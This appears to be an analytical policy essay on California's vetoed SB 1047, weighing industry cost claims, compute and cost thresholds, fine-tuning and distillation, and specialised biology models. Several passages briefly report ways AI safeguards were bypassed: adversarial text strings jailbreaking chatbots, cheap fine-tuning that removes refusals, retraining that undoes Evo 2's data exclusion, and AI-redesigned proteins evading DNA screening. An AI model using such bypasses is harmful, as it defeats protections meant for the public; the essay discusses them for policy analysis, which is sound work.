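The employment figures are much less useful. Encina chose the category because it includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes companies researching aircraft, chemicals and medical devices. Encina called this "one AI-related industry" and named the official category in the body of the paper, but someone who read only the key findings could easily have thought that California had 111,259 AI workers whose jobs depended on the bill.

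Other figures are hard to reconcile. Encina wrote that Bay Area companies were responsible for 59 per cent of AI job postings in the United States, and in the next line that California as a whole had 15.31 per cent. The figures came from different data companies, which must have counted very different things, but Encina used both without comment. It also said the 32 Californian companies on the Forbes list received 91.1 per cent of the world's AI funding, which is hard to believe if the entire Bay Area received 52.6 per cent in 2023. The larger figure probably refers only to money raised by the 50 companies on the list.

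Encina also described the rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 per cent increase, when it is 132 per cent. The error made the growth look smaller, so it did not help Encina's case. But a paper with this many problems was a poor basis for predicting what would happen to an industry.

The Encina paper also states its key findings with more certainty than the body of the paper supports. In the body, relocation "could be attractive", established companies "could" face uncertainty and California "could lose out" on tax, but in the key findings, companies "will" close or leave.

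Encina made a stronger argument about safeguards. It cited 2023 research in which strings of apparently meaningless text got ChatGPT, Claude and other models to produce objectionable content despite their safety training. Encina inferred that a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. This objection rested on experimental evidence and applied to the July text, which required "reasonable assurance". It became weaker later in August, when the standard changed to "reasonable care". The same research also helped the bill's supporters, since it showed that existing safeguards were easy to get around.

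### Start-ups and the $100 million floor

In response to warnings about small companies, Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "the vast majority of AI startups" would have "zero new duties", as would everyone who built applications on other companies' models. He said only a "very small handful" of developers trained models large enough for the bill to cover.

When he wrote this in the spring, his claim described the market, but the bill did not guarantee it. The March text had no cost floor, so it could have covered a start-up that cheaply matched a larger model's performance. By June the bill included the $100 million floor, and his claim was right about almost all start-ups.

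Encina Advisors answered that nobody knew which expenses counted towards the $100 million. It quoted Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, who had asked in June whether a developer should include researchers' salaries, data acquisition, earlier training runs, human feedback, or a base model that someone else had trained.

The bill already settled some of these questions. It counted only the computing power used in training, priced at average cloud rates, and not salaries or data. Midha's question about earlier runs was better, because a developer may train several experimental versions before the final one, and the definition did not specify whether to include their cost. He also had reason to ask about fine-tuning, since the test for fine-tuned models had no minimum cost until August. These corrections were worth asking for, but they were not a reason for a start-up with a $5 million training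 budget to close, because it would have been far below the minimum however it counted its costs.

Encina's own data support Wiener here. Investors put $27.4 billion into Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023 through 803 deals, an average of about $34 million each. That is about a third of what a company would have had to spend on computing for a single covered model, and the typical deal was probably much smaller, because a few very large ones raised the average.

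Encina also repeated Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill would cover many more models, including those of start-ups, as computing power grew. This overlooks the bill's $100 million cost floor. If computing became cheap enough for a developer to train a model with 10^26 operations for less than that, the bill would not cover the model. More start-ups would have been covered only if more of them spent over $100 million on a model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the opposite worry, that dangerous models might one day become so cheap that the Legislature would have to change the floor.

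The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would protect the largest companies from competition. It objected that models built on existing ones received "special treatment", and said this would "inevitably lead" to fewer independent newcomers. But a newcomer below the bill's threshold would have had an advantage, because it had no duties while its largest rivals did. The argument is stronger for a company about to train its first covered model, which would have had to write a protocol and hire an auditor. These costs would be a greater burden for a company with one model than for Google.

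Supporters expected start-ups to benefit. Early versions of the bill required cloud providers and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, said this would help small firms that had to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The passage that Senate staff quoted includes no estimate of how much small firms would save.

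### Would companies have left California?

Like Encina, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted departures, warning Wiener in an August letter that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. OpenAI would have had to comply with the bill, so it knew more than most about how a large developer might react, but it also had a reason to make the threat sound serious.

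The prediction that companies would leave California has a basic flaw, because the duties applied to companies that did business in the state, wherever they were based. A company that moved to Texas would have needed the same protocol and the same audit unless it also stopped serving Californian customers. Encina Advisors suggested that companies might prefer other American states because moving there would cost less than going overseas, but did not discuss what they would gain by moving. A company might still have left to avoid whatever California did next, but that claim is about the state's reputation and needs its own evidence.

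Encina's figures also suggest that leaving would have been expensive. In California, workers in its research category earned 1.41 times the category's national average, yet the state had 20.6 per cent of the jobs. Some of the pay gap may reflect more skilled or senior staff, but employers were evidently willing to pay a great deal to be near the investors, specialists and other companies already there. Encina treated this concentration as a measure of what California could lose, but it is also a reason to expect companies to stay.

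The threat of closure depended on liability, but Encina did not separate the liability SB 1047 would have added from what already existed. California's Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee listed among existing laws, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer whose carelessness contributed to a disaster could therefore have faced lawsuits without SB 1047. The bill would have added specific duties, penalties and enforcement by the Attorney General, and an estimate of its effect on investment needed to isolate the effect of these additions.

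Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can directly check the prediction that it would drive companies out of California. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed in 2025, allows only an indirect test. A researcher would need to compare the developers SB 53 covers with similar AI companies it does not cover, rather than just count departures, since companies also move for electricity, lower taxes or cheaper offices. Even if every covered developer stayed, this would be only modest evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties.

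### The state's costs and the missing comparison

The cost to the state was easier to estimate. According to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), the Senate Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file on 6 May 2024. The committee uses this file to hold bills with significant state costs for later decision. Ten days later, the committee passed an amended version of the bill. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff later estimated the cost at up to $10 million a year.

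Taxpayers might not have paid all of that, because the June text allowed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to charge developers fees to cover its reasonable costs. Removing the regulator in August presumably made the bill cheaper to carry out, but the Attorney General would still have had to enforce it. For comparison, a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 puts the cost to the state's Department of Justice at "likely in the low millions of dollars annually".

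With an estimate of the state's costs, one can at least work out what a proper comparison would have needed. Let D be the damage from a catastrophe, and Δp the amount by which the bill would have reduced the chance of one in a given year. Let S be the annual cost to the state and C the annual cost to developers. Counting only money, the bill would have been worth having if:

Δp × D > S + C

If S is $10 million and developers' costs are ignored, the bill would have had to cut the annual risk of a catastrophe that just reached the $500 million threshold by more than 2 percentage points, or of one as costly as NotPetya by more than 0.1 points. If developers had together spent another $40 million a year, the required reductions would have been 10 points and 0.5 points.

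This simple version leaves out deaths, which were the main reason for the bill, and any useful products the bill might have delayed. But it shows why neither the $500 million threshold nor Encina's industry totals could settle the argument. The threshold is a minimum for D in some of the listed harms, and the totals measure the size of California's AI industry, not C. Neither committee analysis gives a value for Δp or C, and Encina gives none for C. A legislator who thought a $10 billion disaster was a serious possibility could have supported the bill even if it reduced the risk only slightly, while one who thought such disasters were fantasy had no reason to accept even a small cost.

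## Was training compute a sound measure of danger?

SB 1047 used training compute to decide which models it covered, before anyone had tested them. If compute was a poor guide to danger, developers would have paid to test harmless models while the law missed dangerous ones. The bill therefore depended heavily on its threshold of 10^26 operations, and on whether that threshold would still indicate the same level of danger a few years later.

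### Where 10^26 came from

SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis for members. The order did not explain the choice of number. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no policy with a compute threshold had justified its number.

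Wiener's bill used the same compute threshold as the federal order, so a developer could count its operations once and know where it stood under both. But the order mainly required developers to test their models and tell the government about their plans, security measures and results, whereas SB 1047 was stricter and could stop them from releasing a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended such thresholds but thought that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold.

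He gave his own reason for it in a statement that Senate staff quoted. The largest existing models had used about 10^25 operations, so a model trained with more than 10^26 would be larger than any yet tested. He wrote that average performance was "predictably related" to training compute. Performance on any individual task also tended to rise with compute, he acknowledged, "but with less predictability". That limitation matters because the bill was about a few specific abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, not average performance.

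### From average performance to specific dangers

The predictable part of Wiener's claim rests on scaling laws, patterns that researchers have found in the results of past training runs. These relate training compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A typical scaling law has this form:

L = E + A × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Researchers estimate the constants A and b from smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, using ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A developer can use the resulting curve to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it.

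A low loss is only indirectly linked to harm, though. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. For example, if each correlation were 0.8 and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

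Specific abilities can also appear abruptly. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts, and at 95 per cent it succeeds in 60 per cent. Someone who saw only steady improvement on the steps could easily have missed how close models were to completing the task.

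Wiener's conclusion was modest enough to hold despite this. He argued that developers should test such large models because nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise expected more capable models to have dangerous capabilities that nobody had yet observed. This is a good reason to test any model much larger than its predecessors, but it would have supported a threshold of 8 × 10^25 about equally well. It also becomes weaker once developers have tested several models above 10^26 and know what they can do, so Wiener's argument supports a threshold that moves rather than a fixed one.

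### What 10^26 operations cost

The bill also required a covered model to cost more than $100 million to train, and the two tests did not stay in step. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. The cost of a model at the compute threshold is then easy to work out:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
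- At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $139 million.
- At $1.44 per chip-hour, it costs $100 million.

If the price fell below $1.44, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered, although nothing about the model had changed. The table shows how the smallest covered training run would have grown as prices fell.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute a model needed to pass both tests |
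|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called "rather optimistic", and their total implies that each chip does over 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second. By their figures, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have fallen below the bill's $100 million cost threshold from the start, and a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

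Even on the less optimistic figures, the compute test would not have mattered for long. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a $139 million training run would fall to $100 million in about a year. After that, SB 1047 would in practice have regulated models by cost. The change might have come later, because cloud prices can rise when chips are scarce.

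Assembly committee staff warned in their June analysis that the Legislature might one day have to change the cost test. But they did not estimate the cost of 10^26 operations, so members could not have known that the change might be needed within only a year, or that by one published estimate it was already needed.

### The fine-tuning line

The staff saw "a more serious issue" in the bill's treatment of fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. But OpenAI considered 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, enough to begin changing a model's behaviour, and the staff compared this with the 13 trillion tokens in the leaked GPT-4 figures.

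Thirteen trillion tokens is 65 million times as many as 200,000. If each token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in initial training, someone could begin to change the behaviour of a 10^26 model with about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, a twenty-millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold. At the chip speed and price used above, that would take one chip about an hour and cost about $2.

The bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning determined who was responsible for a modified model. If a company stayed below it, the original developer remained responsible, which worried staff. They pointed out that the developer would have to guarantee the model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the original compute, and wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute used in initial training,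 and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. So almost nobody who fine-tuned a covered model would have crossed the threshold and taken over responsibility for it.

The 200,000 tokens are weaker evidence about danger, because a few examples can change a model's tone or teach it to stop refusing requests but probably cannot teach it virology. A developer might reasonably have to guard against people cheaply removing its safeguards, but not against someone spending $20 million to teach the model to design weapons. The bill used the same threshold for both cases. Staff did not claim to know where that threshold should be and hoped that later evidence would show it.

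Wiener's August amendment added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning, but this made little difference to who was covered. At $2 per chip-hour, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $42 million. The cost minimum would have excluded no one who met that threshold unless the price fell below 48 cents per chip-hour or the state lowered the threshold.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

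Hooker thought compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models increasingly beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker attributed such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training.

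Some of this evidence concerns the number of parameters, which is not the same as training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10^23 operations, and Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion, or about 4 × 10^24 operations. Falcon therefore had over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. Llama-3 8B still outperformed Falcon with less compute, so the comparison supports Hooker's argument, though less strongly than the difference in parameters would suggest.

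Llama-3 8B was also about seven months newer. Comparisons like this show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that compute fails to identify the most capable models at any one time, which is what a regulator would use it for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* grants that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but adds that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

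Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that her essay raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They wanted regulators to use compute only as an "initial filter", and to base the precautions for any model it identified on tests of that model's capabilities. A developer can estimate compute before training a model, but cannot do the same for dangerous capabilities, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's data or design. A developer also cannot easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods it would get a weaker model.

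Hooker's objections to the measurement itself are harder to answer. She asked, for instance, whether a developer should count the operations of every part of a model that uses only some of its parts for each query, and whether it should add up the training compute of separately trained models that it combines into one. The enrolled bill did not address either question. Heim and Koessler replied that the details hardly matter when the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a company far above the threshold, but less so for one just below it, at 9 × 10^25 operations, because the counting method could determine whether it needs an auditor.

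SB 1047 partly followed the design that Heim and Koessler recommended, using compute to determine which developers had to test their models and the test results to determine whether they could release them. But Heim and Koessler also thought that developers should be able to drop precautions that proved unnecessary. The April text allowed this through the limited duty exemption. Assembly staff abolished the exemption in June, so a developer that tested a covered model and found it harmless would still have had to pay for an audit every year. Staff explained that the bill was "predicated on the notion" that advanced models above a compute threshold are "inherently risky", so it made little sense to exempt some of them. Hooker attacked this view, and Heim and Koessler took care not to defend it.

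Neither of the two long committee analyses cites Heim and Koessler's paper or Hooker's. Senate staff wrote their analysis before either paper came out. The other analysis, for the June hearing, could have cited Heim and Koessler's, which came out in May, but not Hooker's, which appeared after the hearing. A letter or a witness may have mentioned one of the papers, but members who relied on the staff analyses would not have seen the best case for or against the bill's central measure.

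### How quickly a fixed threshold loses meaning

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that thresholds like the bill's would "become obsolete within a year". Andreessen Horowitz made the same complaint with a bad example. In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, the firm's interviewer claimed that under the bill's parameters a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have been "regulated as a national security threat". Apple advertised that computer as capable of about a billion operations a second. At that speed, it would have needed more than three billion years to perform the 10^26 operations in the bill's threshold.

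The Chamber's prediction deserves a more careful answer, because developers do keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. If that rate continued after the veto, then two years later a developer could have matched a 10^26 model of September 2024 with far less:

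| Halving time | Compute needed two years later | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | $42 million |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the newer model would have been outside the bill on both tests. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous task may fall faster or slower, but there is little doubt that it is falling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper, calls the resulting erosion of thresholds the most widely discussed structural threat to governance based on compute. It adds that a developer can also stay below a threshold by reusing an existing model or training a smaller one on its outputs.

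The April text's clause on similar performance would have covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if they were as capable as a 2024 model trained with that many. The Chamber complained that nobody could tell what the clause meant in practice, and Senate staff agreed that it was unclear. Wiener removed it, which left developers with a compute threshold they could calculate. But as training methods improved, more and more models below the threshold would be as capable as a 2024 model that met it.

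A fixed threshold can still give useful warning. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and that the compute needed for it halves every eight months. It would be about 19 months before anyone could reproduce the ability with less than 10^26. Until then, every developer whose model had the ability would have had a duty to test for it (provided the model cost enough to be covered), and the state could have prepared for versions trained with less compute. A defender of the bill could fairly argue that the threshold only needed to provide this warning.

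Developers passed 10^26 soon after the veto. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimated that xAI had used several times that amount for Grok 3, released in February 2025. Developers rarely publish their own figures, and there is no complete public list of the models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would pass it by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. Wiener had aimed the bill at the next generation of models, so it was meant to cover more of them over time. But 81 protocols and 81 annual audits would have been many more than one might expect from the "very small handful" of developers he described to the Senate committee, even allowing for developers with several models and models that fell below the cost test.

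### Reasoning at run time

The bill counted the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. This omission mattered less when models answered every question immediately, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview do better on hard problems when they spend longer on them. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model below a regulatory threshold for training compute can become as powerful as one above it if extra compute at run time improves it enough. But a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual compute at run time might be unable to use most of it, because performance plateaus and researchers have to find ways past each plateau.

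Regulators cannot easily fix this by adding training and run-time compute together. A developer knows how many operations it used for training, but the number used at run time depends on how each person uses the model. The same model might be below a combined threshold when a student asks about homework and above it when a company runs it for a week on one problem.

Post-training gains were already familiar in 2024. Hooker cites estimates, as do Heim and Koessler, that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By 2025, such techniques had begun to change which models were best. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. This is a clear exception to the pattern that Transformer described. The enrolled bill addressed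 post-training changes in the tests for covered models, by requiring developers to consider what others might do to a model after training, but it left a gap in deciding which models needed those tests.

### The power to update the threshold

Assembly staff accepted in June that the right compute threshold might turn out to be lower or higher than the bill's 10^26 operations. They wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, while 10^26 models might look trivial beside models a thousand times larger. Their solution was to let the state revise the compute thresholds every year from 2027. LawAI, a legal research organisation, later argued in comments on California's AI policy that any threshold will become obsolete and that lawmakers should make thresholds quick and easy to update.

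The enrolled bill gave the job of updating the compute threshold to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider the scientific literature, similar federal thresholds and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. It would also have had to consider how much compute developers had used for covered models that proved dangerous. The list did not mention dangerous models that were not covered, which would have been the best evidence that the threshold was too high. The federal threshold ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

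The larger problem was that the agency could not change the cost test. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the level in the European Union's AI Act, a model of that size would still have been outside the bill, because it costs only about $14 million to train at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the smallest model the agency could have reached would have used about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, only 28 per cent below the original threshold. At $1.44 or less per chip-hour, lowering the threshold would have had no effect. The agency could have exempted harmless models by raising the threshold as far as the evidence justified, but it had almost no power to add dangerous models that were cheap to train.

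## Could smaller models be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered?

SB 1047 gave the state almost no way to extend the bill's coverage to dangerous models that were cheap to train, which matters only if such models exist or soon will. From the spring of 2024, the bill's opponents claimed that such models already existed. In September, Newsom gave a milder version of that claim as one of his reasons for the veto. Neither he nor the opponents cited a study for it. Some evidence was available, but it fits Newsom's version much better than the opponents'.

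### From the coalition's letters to the veto message

Before the hearing on 2 April, the coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks" than large, high-performing ones. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the passage in their analysis but did not say whether they agreed. The coalition repeated it word for word in an 8 May letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association and one of the ten signatories. The letter gave no example of a small model that posed a great risk, and its only footnote cites a White House fact sheet on President Biden's executive order for a different point.

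In August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no and warned that "critical harms caused by less costly and more efficient AI models" could continue unchecked, but it cited no study for this. Five weeks later, Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill targeted, but he named no study, model or incident.

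Newsom's staff could have borrowed the idea from the coalition, which sent a copy of its May letter to his legislative office, but similar wording does not prove that they did. The idea is obvious to anyone looking at a law with a size threshold, and other opponents had it too. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, for example, criticized the bill for leaving out "threats from less advanced models". Newsom's sentence also differs from the coalition's versions. He wrote about what may happen, while the coalition wrote about what small models can already do, and only he used the word "specialized".

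The claim returned to where it started in January 2025, when CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) repeated the August wording and, shortly afterwards, quoted Newsom's. Neither statement is a finding, though a reader could easily take them for two separate ones.

The same paper described SB 1047 as a response to "threats that in no way appear to be imminent". That is hard to reconcile with critical harms from small models that "can continue to be developed". CalChamber may have had lesser harms in mind, because it believed the bill's definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns. Small models can write phishing emails, but a phishing campaign would have counted as a critical harm only if it did damage on the catastrophic scale the bill required.

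### Three different claims

"Less performant", "more efficient" and "specialized" models could be dangerous for different reasons. A less performant model may do a lot of harm if a hospital or a power company relies on it. A more efficient general model may match a frontier model at a fraction of the cost. A specialized model may be very good at one dangerous task and useless at everything else. These claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

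| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Would the bill's March text have covered such a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A model built for one field can be extremely dangerous in that field | A comparison of what people achieve with that model, with a frontier model and with neither | Probably not, because it would do badly on general benchmarks |
| A cheaper general model can match a dangerous frontier model | Both models' results on the same dangerous tasks, and the compute used to train each | Yes, if it performed as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
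| Small models do more everyday harm because of how people use them | Records of injuries and losses, sorted by model and by use | No |

### Models built for chemistry and biology

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", a 2022 paper by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on specialised models. It describes an experiment at a small American drug company, which had a model that proposed new molecules and normally marked down any that looked toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological security, the researchers made it favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and it rated some of the new ones as even more toxic.

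The study is good evidence that a small model, costing less than $100 million, can generate dangerous ideas, but it only weakly supports the claim that such a model can help someone cause mass casualties. The researchers made none of the molecules, so they did not test the model's predictions. An attacker would also have to produce the chemical, and a longer list of poisons adds little to the danger if making them is the hard part. Chemists have known how to make nerve agents for decades, and a Japanese cult killed people with one in 1995 without any help from AI.

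President Biden's executive order had set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. It was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 that applied to other models. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $139,000. Wiener copied only the higher threshold into SB 1047. The lower one would have had no effect there, because the bill also had a $100 million cost floor.

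The federal order, which the coalition's letter cited, was therefore a precedent for covering small specialised models. The coalition did not ask Wiener to copy that part of the order. Newsom did not mention it either, although it would have been his best example of a government acting on the worry he described. The order gave no evidence for the number, so it does not show that federal officials' concern was justified.

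Developers had passed the lower threshold by then. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model it had trained with about 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $1.4 million at the same price. ESM3 designed a fluorescent protein that worked in the laboratory, although its sequence was only 58 per cent identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. The model had 98 billion parameters, so it was small only compared with the ones SB 1047 covered. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and some toxins before training the version it released openly, so it evidently thought misuse was possible.

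Later work has made Newsom's prediction look more plausible. In March 2025, the US National Academies report "The Age of AI in the Life Sciences" concluded that biological AI tools could design fairly simple things such as individual molecules, but not a self-replicating pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Six months later, King and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, reported in "Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models" that they had used AI to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria and cannot harm people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

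One of the models King and colleagues used, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of the bill's threshold. Their work did not refute the National Academies, because they started from one of the smallest and best-understood viruses known, and it infects bacteria, not humans. About 95 per cent of their designs failed, even though the team were experts with a well-equipped laboratory. But designing a whole working genome was a large step beyond designing a single protein, and they did it without a model the bill would have covered.

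Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model did badly when they tested it on such viruses. In November 2025 Black and colleagues reported in "Open-weight genome language model safeguards" that further training could partly undo this precaution. The retrained model scored 0.6 on one test of its predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a poor score, but it suggests that leaving out data is a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

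A separate experiment tested the screening software that makers of custom DNA use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, published it in October 2025 as "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools". They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, then ran the resulting 70,000-plus variants through four screening programs, which missed many of them. After the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

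The "International AI Safety Report 2026", written by a large group of scientists under Bengio, reported that 13 of the 57 best-performing biological AI tools in the index it drew on (23 per cent) had a high potential for misuse. Developers had released eight of those 13 fully openly. The report also found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are expert judgements about what the tools can do, not measurements of what an attacker achieved with them.

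No study has yet compared people who have a specialised model with people who have a frontier model or neither. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether specialised models are "equally or even more dangerous", only that some of them can do things that would worry a biologist. Specialised models are also hard to use, because a genome model, for example, produces strings of letters, and the user has to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer. For now, the danger probably comes only from people with a good deal of training.

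A general model could reduce that obstacle by running the specialised tool for a novice. SB 1047 would have covered some of these cases. The June text, with amendments proposed by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), counted a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative, and required the covered model's developer to assess the risks of derivatives. The developer would therefore have had reason to test the model with a protein-design tool attached. The bill would not have covered the same tool used by an expert alone or with a cheaper chatbot.

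### Cheaper general models

The claim about efficient general models is much better supported, though most of the evidence appeared after the veto. Training methods had been improving for years, so everyone could expect the cost of a given ability to fall, but many people were surprised by how quickly developers could move abilities from a large model to a small one.

On the day of the veto, the AI researcher Ashwinee Panda predicted that dangerous abilities would start appearing in small models as more people copied the leading companies' methods of distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. For that reason, Panda called Newsom's veto "remarkably prescient" in a comment reproduced on thezvi, a blog by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Panda explained how a small model might become dangerous, which Newsom and the coalition had not done.

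Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable parameters. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million by the company's estimate. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but SB 1047's cost test might have excluded them too. The training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, again by the rule of six. R1 was therefore far below both of the bill's thresholds, yet it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics.

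DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own worked answers. Its paper, "DeepSeek-R1", gives the results on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
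| Mid-sized model trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small model trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not published | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The small model beat GPT-4o by 46 percentage points on mathematics and scored about the same on science. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it scored only 47 per cent on the contest. Most of the mid-sized model's gain over ordinary models of its size therefore seems to have come from training on R1's answers.

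These scores measure performance on mathematics and science exams, not the ability to help make weapons. The science column suggests that a small model picks up a way of reasoning more easily than knowledge, perhaps because it has less room to store facts. If making a weapon depends mainly on obscure facts, distillation will help an attacker less than the mathematics column implies. OpenAI has never published o1's training compute, so R1 does not prove that a model outside the bill had matched one the bill covered. But it comes close enough to proving this that Wiener's supporters could no longer assume that covered models would stay far more capable than the rest.

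Distillation needs a teacher model, so a law that requires frontier developers to look for dangerous abilities can still give early warning about smaller models. But the June text of the bill only required a developer's testing procedure to address the chance that someone would use a covered model to "create another covered model" with hazardous capabilities. The text did not mention the more likely case, in which someone uses a covered model to create a small model that the bill did not cover.

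### How far behind are small models?

People often answer this question with estimates for open-weight models, which can be enormous. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than a third of the bill's threshold. Meanwhile, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4o mini, a small model whose parameters it kept secret. The delay before an open-weight model catches up therefore shows when the public can download an ability, but not how cheaply somebody can train or run a model that has it.

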